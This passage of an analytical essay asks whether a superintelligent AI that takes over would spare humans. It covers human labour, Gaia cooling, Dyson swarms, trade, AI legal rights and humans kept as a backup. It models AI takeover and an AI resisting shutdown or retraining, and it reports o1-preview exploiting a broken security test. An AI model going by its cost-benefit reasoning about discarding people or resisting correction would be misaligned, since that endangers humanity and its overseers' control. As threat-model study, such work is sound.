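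He gives some reasons why space might be easier. Sunlight is abundant, equipment fails for fewer reasons, and AI systems could experiment without breaking human laws or harming anyone. He also suggests that conditions near Earth are stable, but a satellite in low orbit can pass between sunlight and shadow about 15 times a day, with large changes in temperature. His comparison also depends on people having already solved the basic problems of building a facility in space. An agent that had to start with an asteroid and a few robots would have a much harder job.

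### What the dependence protects

An AI that needs human workers has a strong reason not to kill them, but it also has a reason to stop needing them. Workers can fall ill, go on strike or refuse to maintain the machines, and an AI that wants to settle other stars has to learn to manage without them anyway. Yamakawa suggests that people could use their physical abilities to bargain with AI, and might delay self-sufficient AI to keep that advantage. But an AI that wanted to survive might resist, and a useful partnership could become a conflict.

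A patient agent could be careful about ending its dependence on human labour. If its chips lasted six years, it could wait about 12 years, until machines had replaced every chip twice without human help. That delay would be trivial compared with a trillion-year future. An AI that expected people to switch it off next month would be under much more pressure to risk acting early.

Either way, the protection would be brief for a long-lived agent. Lee's median of 50 years is one 20-billionth of a trillion years. If machines could never become self-sufficient, the agent would need human labour for as long as it existed. But human bodies are made of ordinary matter, and an agent with a million years to study them might learn to grow its own workers. Any reason to keep people after that would have to be something other than their everyday labour, such as holding them in reserve.

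AI's dependence on human labour also wouldn't protect everyone. Tens of millions of workers are less than 1% of the world's population. They would need farmers, doctors and teachers, and probably their families, but an AI could meet those needs while leaving most of humanity to die.

The workers also might not have any say in what the AI did. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. The AI might not need to use force, since people already maintain data centres for wages. Yamakawa thinks many would accept the relationship if it improved their lives. Planned Obsolescence also allows that AI could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks.

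AI Impacts doubts that an AI could enslave or persuade all the workers it needs, because there are so many of them in so many places. This is a good point about today's economy, but it weakens with each job that machines take over. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers could be enough. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI, work out how many people could "drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and track how many are still needed over time.

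## Lovelock's claim that machines would need living things to cool the Earth

Machines that no longer needed human workers might still need plants and plankton. The British scientist James Lovelock argued this in *Novacene* (2019), a book he wrote at the age of 99. He expected artificial intelligence to lead to electronic beings that design themselves, which he called cyborgs even though they have no living parts. His argument runs as follows:

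1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cooler than it would otherwise be.
3. Electronic beings can't survive on an overheated Earth either.
4. They will therefore protect living things, including humans.

Nobody disputes that the Sun is brightening. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use the formula

S/S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38t/4.55)

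where S/S₀ is the Sun's brightness compared with today's and t is the time from now in billions of years. The Sun will be about 9% brighter in a billion years and 20% brighter in two billion. The rest of the argument is less secure.

### How living things cool the planet

Lovelock relied on the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It treats the Earth's life, rocks, air and oceans as a single self-regulating system that stays fit for life. According to *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books, he thought the Sun's brightening over the past 3.5 billion years would have heated the surface to 50°C and sterilised the planet if life had not prevented it.

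The main cooling mechanism removes carbon dioxide (CO₂), which traps heat, from the air. Volcanoes release the gas, and it dissolves in rain. The rain reacts with rocks and washes the carbon into the sea, where tiny organisms build it into shells that become chalk and limestone. The reaction between rain and rock, called weathering, goes faster in a warmer climate, so it works like a thermostat. Plants also speed it up. In *Gaia’s Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock writes that if all this carbon had returned to the air, the Earth would be a hot, dead planet like Venus.

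Plants also cool their surroundings by evaporating water. Bryan Appleyard, a journalist who helped Lovelock finish the book, describes Lovelock's comparison between a slate roof and a conifer on a hot day. Evaporation cools the tree, but the vapour releases the heat when it condenses, so the process mostly moves heat around.

In 1983, Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a simulation called Daisyworld to show how a planet could regulate itself without planning. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white ones reflect sunlight. As the star brightens, white daisies do better and spread, which holds the temperature down.

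Watson later doubted that life regulates the climate on every planet where it exists. He suggested that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate stayed stable, so we would find ourselves on one even if such planets were rare. If he is right, the Earth's past stability is weak evidence that its climate will stay stable enough for a machine to rely on.

### How hot a lifeless Earth would be

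Rocks and seawater would do some of this cooling without life. Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that calcium carbonate, which chalk is made of, would still settle on the seafloor once seawater held enough of it. *Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) estimates that if land plants suddenly disappeared, the Earth would warm by about 7°C, to an average of 22°C.

*The effect of a biosphere on the habitable timespan of stagnant-lid planets* (2024) gives Lovelock more support. In its model of planets without moving tectonic plates, life keeps the surface below about 35°C for almost the whole habitable period, while a lifeless planet heats steadily to about 80°C and then its water evaporates.

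The Earth does have moving plates, and its seafloor also absorbs CO₂. *Constraining the climate and ocean pH of the early Earth* (2018) tested the extreme assumption that life had made weathering on land up to a thousand times faster over the Earth's history. In the model, the young Earth stayed below 50°C despite its much slower weathering on land, because CO₂ uptake by the seafloor compensated. Without that uptake, temperatures near 100°C became possible.

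Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere. After 4.5 billion simulated years, the model matched 19 measured features of the preindustrial Earth, including its temperature. Because the researchers set out to reproduce those features, the match shows only that a lifeless Earth could be this cool.

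Life therefore probably cools the Earth, but perhaps by only a few degrees. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate simulations also reveal a conflict between keeping the planet cool and keeping its plants alive:

| Years from now | Average temperature if CO₂ stays at 400 parts per million | CO₂ that would keep the Earth near 15°C (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15°C | 400 |
| 500 million | 23°C | 135 |
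| 1 billion | 28°C | 34 |
| 1.5 billion | 36°C | 6 |
| 2 billion | 75°C | 0.45 |

Most plants need about 150 parts per million of CO₂ by the usual estimate, and hardier ones such as maize need about 10. Machines that wanted a cool planet but did not care about plants could strip CO₂ from the air. This could keep the Earth at its present temperature for two billion years, but it would starve most plants long before then.

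The natural thermostat might do the same thing more slowly. But *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) suggests that weathering may respond only weakly to temperature, in which case heat would kill land plants before a lack of CO₂ did. Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that plants could last at most about 1.8 billion years, which is less than 0.2% of the future of an agent with a trillion years ahead of it.

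### Machines can stand more heat than people

Lovelock put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet, "even silicon-based intelligence", at an average temperature of 47°C. Beyond this point, he argued, water vapour would trap so much heat that the Earth would end up like Venus. Chips themselves can tolerate more heat, and manufacturers typically rate ordinary ones for surroundings of up to 70°C and industrial ones for up to 85°C.

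In a 2016 Guardian interview quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Lovelock had said that robots "could accommodate infinitely greater change" in the climate than people can. People and many other species would be in trouble well before 47°C. The table combines Haqq-Misra and Wolf's limits for plants with others from Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

| What happens | Average temperature of the Earth |
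|---|---|
| Biodiversity may collapse, if the warming is fast | 21°C |
| Large areas become too hot for humans and other mammals | 27°C |
| Lovelock's limit | 47°C |
| Most land plants die | 50°C |
| The planet starts losing its water to space | 47 to 67°C |
| All land plants die | 65°C |

Machines and people therefore share an interest in avoiding the highest temperatures, but not in staying below 27°C. If CO₂ stayed at its present level, the Earth would pass 27°C in about 900 million years and 47°C in about 1.6 billion. During the 700 million years between, much of the planet would be unlivable for people but still within Lovelock's limit for machines. The machines would also lose little computing power, because the Landauer limit is only 11% higher at 47°C than at 15°C.

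### Heat from the machines themselves

Machines could overheat the Earth long before the Sun does, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If waste heat adds a fraction q to the absorbed sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

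in degrees, where 288 K is the present average temperature. Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C. The next table applies the formula to larger amounts, starting from the world's energy use in 2022 and assuming growth of 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800.

| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of 2022 energy use | Years of growth |
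|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 60 | 210 |
| 6°C | 9% | 500 | 320 |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,000 | 350 |
| 32°C (Lovelock's limit) | 52% | 3,100 | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam warn that the real warming would probably be greater, because the model leaves out further changes in the atmosphere. Waste heat of 1% is 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as the 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

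Living things could do little about such fast growth. The weathering thermostat takes about half a million years to respond, while machines growing at this rate would reach Lovelock's limit in four centuries.

Solar power would cause less warming, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels collect, and only the light that the ground would otherwise have reflected adds heat. Perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear plant producing the same energy. If they covered the whole planet, the formula gives an average temperature of about 42°C. That is within Lovelock's limit, but the panels would leave no room for plants.

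Heat therefore limits computing on Earth with or without living things. A power budget of 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs is about 1 part in 300 billion of the Sun's output, so an agent that wanted much more would have to compute in space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes moving data centres off the planet for this reason.

### Mirrors and shades

Lovelock suggested that machines could cool the Earth with mirrors. Offsetting the Sun's extra brightness a billion years from now would require reflecting about 8% of incoming sunlight. Even perfect mirrors on the ground would have to cover about 42 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of all land, and clouds would increase the area needed. The mirrors would also take space from the plants they are meant to protect.

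A shade in space would need an area of at least 11 million square kilometres, a little more than Canada's. This is far beyond present engineering, but machines that spread the work over a billion years would need to build only about one and a half football pitches of shade a year, plus replacements for worn parts.

The machines could also leave the Earth. In BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock says that they might eventually find somewhere more comfortable, but that nowhere else in the Solar System is better than the Earth. This is true for people, but he also expected the machines to need neither oxygen nor water, so an orbit around the Sun or a base on the Moon, where no ocean can boil, would have fewer drawbacks for them.

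### Needing plankton is not needing people

If machines needed life to cool the Earth, they would need the organisms that do the cooling, such as plankton, forests and soil microbes, but not necessarily humans. Life had influenced the climate for billions of years before humans appeared about 300,000 years ago. A writer in the London Review of Books doubts that people are necessary for controlling the climate and wonders if the machines would keep us out of nostalgia.

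Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he also expected the machines to become thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people, in which case they would have little need for human intelligence.

Lovelock's argument could even count against people. Industry has raised CO₂ from about 280 parts per million to more than 400, and he thought overpopulation was part of the problem. A machine whose only goal was to cool the Earth might protect the forests by keeping people out of them.

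A cautious machine might preserve every species because it didn't know which ones mattered. That uncertainty is a better reason to spare people, at least for a while. But humans' role is easier to judge than most species', because there is a lot of evidence of how the climate worked without them.

### How long the reason could last

Lovelock did not expect the arrangement to last. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book, he writes that the machines will need us and the rest of the living world "initially at least". Later, they might redesign the planet to suit themselves. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* describes Lovelock's vision of plants that generate electricity and trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. With few or no green plants left, oxygen levels would plummet. "Eventually, organic Gaia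 will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he didn't imagine the machines would grieve for humans.

Lovelock was also unsure whether the machines would care about the Sun. In Powell's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he says that beings who think 10,000 times faster than we do may not worry about something so far in the future. At that speed, a billion years would feel like ten trillion. But an agent patient enough to plan for the brightening Sun would also be patient enough to build a shade.

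Sudden disasters give machines a more immediate reason to protect life. Lovelock feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the Earth's natural cooling, and that a warmer planet would have less margin to withstand them. He thought the average temperature was very unlikely to reach 47°C in the imaginable future, but suggested that 30°C might be a tipping point. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, the Earth is still stable at 36°C, but the simulations don't include asteroid strikes.

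Machines that still had most of their hardware on Earth would take a serious risk by letting the living world die. It repairs itself, needs almost no maintenance from them and has survived for billions of years, while a new sunshade might fail in unforeseen ways. They would have good reason to leave the living world alone until a replacement had worked for a long time. After that, they might prefer to use the forests' land for solar panels.

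## The cost of leaving Earth its sunlight, and what humans could trade for it

Machines in space could collect the Sun's light before it reached the Earth. In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that cares nothing for humans would not give up even the tiny fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth receives to keep them alive.

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH and had about $170 billion at the time, and gets $77. Arnault could spare that much without noticing, but he won't give it to a stranger who asks for it. He will pay $77 only in exchange for something he wants.

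Commenters on the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that he has to turn strangers down because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than three times his fortune, while the agent would have only one Earth to spare. Others replied that humanity would still be competing with countless other causes, including every other species and earlier generations of AI. The comparison does support the narrow point Yudkowsky intended, that the agent would still need a reason to spare Earth even though doing so would take only a small share of the solar system's resources.

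### Whether an agent would want all the light

The argument also assumes that the agent has a use for nearly all the Sun's light. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure favours such agents. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

He also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program and find hidden text, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that it could control the software running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

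Yudkowsky's other example is a chess program that contests every pawn even when it is winning. One commenter offered a counterexample, a program trained to win at the board game Hex. Once it is certain to win, it takes longer than it needs to, because a slow win earns the same reward as a quick one. Similarly, an agent whose goals could all be fully achieved might leave most of the sunlight alone. But Yudkowsky expects a trained agent's goals to have many parts, and a single open-ended part would give it a use for more energy. Even an agent that makes little effort itself might build another that works harder on its behalf.

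### What a Dyson swarm would do to the Earth

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could capture almost all of the Sun's light. The collectors in its Dyson swarm are mirrors that focus light onto heat engines and solar cells. Machines would make the mirrors from the planet Mercury and place them at about its distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

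Taking Mercury apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They would use the power to launch material for new collectors, which would supply more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the light they catch as useful power
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet
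- turning the material into working collectors takes five years
- half of the planet is suitable for making collectors.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four. That looks too fast, because lifting most of Mercury in four years takes about 10²² watts. If the machines produced an equal amount of waste heat, the planet's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. A more realistic schedule could take thousands of years, which is still short for an agent that expects to last trillions of years.

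A complete swarm would darken the Earth but not necessarily freeze it. Unless the swarm directed its waste heat elsewhere, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants can't use.

### The price of a gap

The agent could leave a moving gap in the swarm to follow the Earth through the year, or a permanent ring-shaped gap covering every direction the Earth passes through. If the Sun were a point of light, the moving gap would take up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere and the ring about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

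But the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth gets light from the Sun's whole face. The smaller gap would be about 5,000 km wide and would let through about 1/30,000 of normal daylight. People on Earth would need a gap about 860,000 km across to see the whole Sun.

| Type of gap | Share of the sphere if the Sun were a point | Share with the Sun's real size |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with the Earth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
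| Permanent ring | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

Most of the light passing through the larger gaps would miss the Earth, and collectors further out could catch it, so the agent's energy loss could stay close to Yudkowsky's figure. A moving gap also looks more practical than a ring. Any free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so ordinary collectors couldn't keep a ring clear, but they could turn edge-on for a few hours whenever they passed in front of the Earth.

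With only a gap in the swarm, the Earth would receive the swarm's heat as well as normal sunlight, and by Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat, its average temperature would rise above 80°C. The agent would also have to aim its heat away from the Earth or reflect it with a mirror that had a hole for the sunlight. Even a mirror with a hundred times the Earth's cross-section would have less than a millionth of the swarm's area, so it would take few of the agent's resources. The arrangement would need upkeep because collectors fail and drift, and an agent that stopped maintaining the gap could end up shading the Earth unintentionally.

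Feeding people would take even less energy. Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, half of Dyson's figure. That is 2 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives. Growing the food under lamps would multiply the figure, but an agent that wanted only to keep people alive, using as few resources as possible, would probably move them into shelters and let the forests die.

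### What comparative advantage promises

The usual argument that humans could pay for their sunlight relies on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

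| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore benefit from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, which saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

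The result would still hold if Freedonia became a million times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made. This is why some people expect that humans will always have something to sell to AI.

The principle compares trade with no contact, and it assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. Suppose a Sylvanian field feeds the worker who farms it and leaves two hot dogs a day to sell, while Freedonian machines could get a hundred a day from the same field. Freedonia gains more from trade than from no contact, but it gains most by taking the field. Yudkowsky gives the example of European settlers in the Americas, who often gained more by taking people's land than they could have by trading with them.

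The principle also doesn't guarantee that a worker can live on what the work earns. An agent will pay no more for a job than it would cost to do the job some other way. If a person needs 100 watts of food and a machine can do the same work on one watt, the agent will offer at most one watt's worth of pay. Both sides would gain from that trade, but the worker would still starve. Something similar happened to horses after cars arrived, when many could still do useful work but the work was worth less than their hay.

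People could earn more than one watt for their work while the agent's machines are scarce. If a machine could do other work worth far more than one watt, the agent should pay a person more than that to free the machine. But an agent that can copy its software and build more hardware will keep adding machines until another one is worth no more than it costs, and human wages will then fall to that cost.

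Employing people also means explaining the work, checking it and waiting for it. One commenter compared this to accepting a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's help might be worth less than nothing, even if the adult has plenty of other things to do.

People who own land or energy could live on the rent even if their labour were worthless, as long as powerful agents respected their property.

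### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that law could keep humans and AI trading peacefully. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

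Threatening to punish the system would do little good, since it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off wouldn't help much either, because people might break the promise later. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have.

A contract in which humans and AI agreed not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of billions more deals would make peace worth more than a quick victory. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer for longer than many expect. People might remain better than AI at some jobs, and even after AI surpasses them at every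 job, they might still have a comparative advantage in some.

The proposal depends on humans being able to enforce a contract or refuse to work, so it fits the early years of AI much better than the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are no panacea. A court can do little to an agent nobody can arrest, and an agent that can take what people produce by force has no need to pay for it.

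Other AI systems might enforce the rules instead, if each of them feared being robbed by the rest. Violence also has downsides, even for the strong. One commenter noted that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but would gain nothing from it. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a superintelligence's technology could let it defeat humanity with almost no effort or losses.

Since the case for peace rests on the value of future deals, a patient agent might seem especially likely to keep the peace. That depends on whether trading is worth more to it than owning everything. Let v be the yearly value of trade to the agent, w the yearly value of what it could do with humanity's land and energy, C the one-off cost of taking them, and r its yearly discount rate. Taking them pays if

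(w − v) / r > C

If trade is worth more than the land and energy, the left side is negative and the agent should never attack. But suppose w is larger than v by 1 and C is 1,000. An agent that discounts at 1% a year values the extra income at 100 and leaves people alone. One that discounts at 0.001% a year values it at 100,000 and attacks. A patient agent can also wait until C, the loss from a fight, is small.

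### A model of an agent that takes what it does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that nobody can stop, in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state and picks the plan with the highest total.

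The agent is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region has the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and never uses up what the agent put in. Building solar panels is an example over a long enough period, because the panels return the energy used to build them.

Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region, and that the resources it yields would let the agent do better elsewhere. Let u be the best score the agent can get in all the other regions without those resources, and u′ a higher score that it can get with them. If it is indifferent to the region, every best plan involves taking resources from it. The same is true of an agent that cares a little, as long as

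u′ − u > Δ

where Δ is the greatest difference that the state of the region could make to the agent's score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, but burning permanently turns the digit into an X. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose the humans' region reads 1011 and the other region reads 0000. Each 1 is worth w points in the humans' region and one point in the other.

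If the agent leaves the humans alone, it can burn two 0s in the other region and turn the remaining two into 1s, for a total of 2 + 3w. It can usually do better than that:

| Value of w | What the agent does to 1011 | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | burns all four digits | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | burns the 0 and one of the 1s | 3 + 2w |
| More than 1 | turns the 0 into a 1 | 4w + 1 |

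If the agent's concern for the humans' region, w, is small, it makes no difference to what the agent does. If w is large, the agent improves the region by its own standards. Humans who liked their 0 lose it in both cases. Leaving them alone is as good as interfering only when w is exactly 1.

In the model, an agent likewise trades with humans only while trade yields more than taking. Access to asteroids would not lead it to spare the Earth, since it can use both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that living things hold about 10⁸ joules per square metre of land. Over all the world's land, this equals the Sun's output in 40 microseconds, but in the model the energy is still worth collecting if doing so uses less energy than it yields.

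These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, is not part of the world it acts on, and can always use more resources. Only the final state counts, so delay alone doesn't matter to the agent, and leaving the Earth until last would not protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model isn't suited to agents with limited abilities, and that it handles rivals only if the agent can predict what they will do. Within these limits, the model supports Yudkowsky's claim about an indifferent agent.

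### Whether slight concern would be enough

Most critics of the essay accepted that an indifferent agent would take the sunlight, but doubted that the agent would be completely indifferent. If leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up so little, even a slight concern for humans might be enough reason to do it. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people already spend far more than that on protecting animals that are of no use to them.

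In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates what an AI that had already seized all power would give up by sparing people. He thinks it would mainly lose time. Fast industrial growth could boil the oceans, so the AI would have to build shelters and move people into them first. He expects this to take less than a month, and very probably less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Preserving the Earth itself would take up more, but probably still less than a billionth.

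Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support his estimate. They calculate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and that this number falls by roughly one a year as the universe expands. A delay of four years would therefore put about a billionth of those galaxies out of reach.

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be enough. Some of that motive might come from outside, for example from aliens who would offer the AI something in return for sparing us. He still expects about half of humanity to die after a takeover, partly because killing people might help the AI win, and he puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who accepted much of the reasoning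 put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%.

Another reader pointed out a gap in this reply: an agent that values something slightly may still spend nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an agent might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping the humans. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, too, an agent's concern for a region protects it only if that concern outweighs what the agent could do with the region's resources elsewhere.

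Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This describes people reasonably well, but nobody knows whether an AI would inherit the trait.

The agent would also have to care about humans in the right way. An agent that cared slightly about something like human beings might prefer to replace us with an improved version. And if very small preferences can decide the Earth's fate, a small wish to rebuild it as a monument could count as much as a small wish to leave it alone. Yudkowsky is therefore right that humans aren't safe just because leaving Earth its sunlight would take few of the agent's resources, but his critics are right that this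 greatly reduces how much the agent would need to care.

### What delay costs when there are rivals

An agent without rivals could spend a year looking after people and lose almost nothing, but in a race that year could be decisive. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors grow from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 31 years, so their area doubles about every seven months on average. A builder that started a month after its rival would have about 10% less collector area at any moment during construction, and one that started a year late would have less than a third as much.

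Holding back industry on Earth while people moved to safety would set an agent back more than leaving a gap in the swarm. Greenblatt lists such a race as one of the main ways that slight concern for humans could fail to protect them. Another is that a busy agent might never get round to such a minor goal, as people and companies often don't.

Rivals can make an agent hurry even if it doesn't want the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that each civilisation might prefer to leave the universe empty but still send out probes, for fear that another will take everything first. Agents that could trust each other to wait would not have this reason to hurry, so each could accept the month's delay.

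Humans might also become rivals by building another superintelligence. Yudkowsky's allies think this gives the agent a reason to get rid of us. But an agent that has already taken over would need little power to guard people. Even if the guards used ten times as much power as the bodies of the people they watched, they would need only 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. Humans are most dangerous to the agent early on, when it is still weak and a guard might fail.

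### Whether a longer life changes the price

An agent that leaves the Earth its sunlight gives up a fixed amount of energy, however long the agent lives. Over the five billion years that the Sun has left, the Earth will receive as much energy as the whole Sun gives off in about two years and three months. For an agent that used every star in the Milky Way, this would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the total energy, using Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 250 billion stars and assuming that the other stars each supplied as much energy as the Sun.

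An agent that doesn't discount the future loses only the galaxies that move out of reach while it waits. An agent that does discount the future also places less value on whatever it gets later.

| Agent's yearly discount rate | Share of its future that a month's delay costs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 in 10 million |
| None | 2 in 100 billion |

Patience therefore makes mercy much cheaper, as long as no rival is about to take the agent's place. (Greenblatt adds that very impatient AI systems would be less likely to seize power in the first place.)

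A longer life increases the total at stake. A month's delay might lose the agent only a tiny share of the future, but that share is about a twelfth of a galaxy, or some 20 billion stars. An agent willing to give up a fixed share of its resources will spare the Earth however large the total becomes. An agent that values humans at only a fixed amount, say ten stars, will spare the Earth if it expects to own one solar system and would lose little by waiting, but not if a month's wait would lose it billions of stars.

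The agent also has to keep choosing to leave Earth its sunlight. If it had even a one-in-a-billion chance each year of permanently changing its mind, Earth would have less than a 1% chance of keeping its sunlight until the Sun ran out of hydrogen.

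## Keeping humans as a backup, a source of information or a sign of good conduct

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the solar system's energy, so even a very small benefit could give an indifferent agent a reason to do it. People might restart the machines after a disaster, or teach the agent things it couldn't learn elsewhere, though their everyday labour would not be a benefit once machines do the same work. Sparing them might also reassure other powers that the agent is safe to deal with.

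### Restarting the machines after a disaster

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for keeping humans as a backup in the 2025 essay *Living with AGI*. A severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide malfunction might disable every robot and computer at once, including the ones that repair the others, but human brains would keep working. People also heal, look after themselves and improvise when something unplanned happens. If they relied on the agent for food and comfort, they would want to get it running again.

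The case for keeping humans as a backup is strongest for failures that affect all of an agent's copies together, which more copies can't prevent. The agent's machines may all share a flaw because the agent designed them, but humans probably don't share it because they evolved. A human population could also watch over a sleeping agent for longer than an alarm clock would last, because humans reproduce.

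A made-up example shows how much such a backup could be worth. Let V be the value of keeping people, as a share of everything the agent could achieve in its future:

V = F × m × h − c − r

Here F is the chance that all the machine maintainers fail, m is the chance that any further machine backup fails too, and h is the chance that people then restore the agent. The agent loses c by sparing the Earth, and r is the chance that people build a rival that takes everything.

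Suppose F is one in a million and h is 10%. With no further backup, m is 1, and keeping people is worth 10⁻⁷ of the future. That is 200 times the 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ the agent gives up by keeping them, so it should keep them.

Now suppose the agent seals some very different machines underground, and they would work in 999 out of 1,000 such disasters. People would then matter only if the machines failed too, so the value of people as a backup falls to 10⁻¹⁰, a fifth of what it takes to keep them. If people also have a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival, the expected loss is ten times what they were worth as the only backup.

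| Further machine backup | Chance of a rival | Value of keeping people (V) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Works 99.9% of the time | 0 | −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| None | 1 in a million | −9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Works 99.9% of the time | 1 in a million | −1 × 10⁻⁶ |

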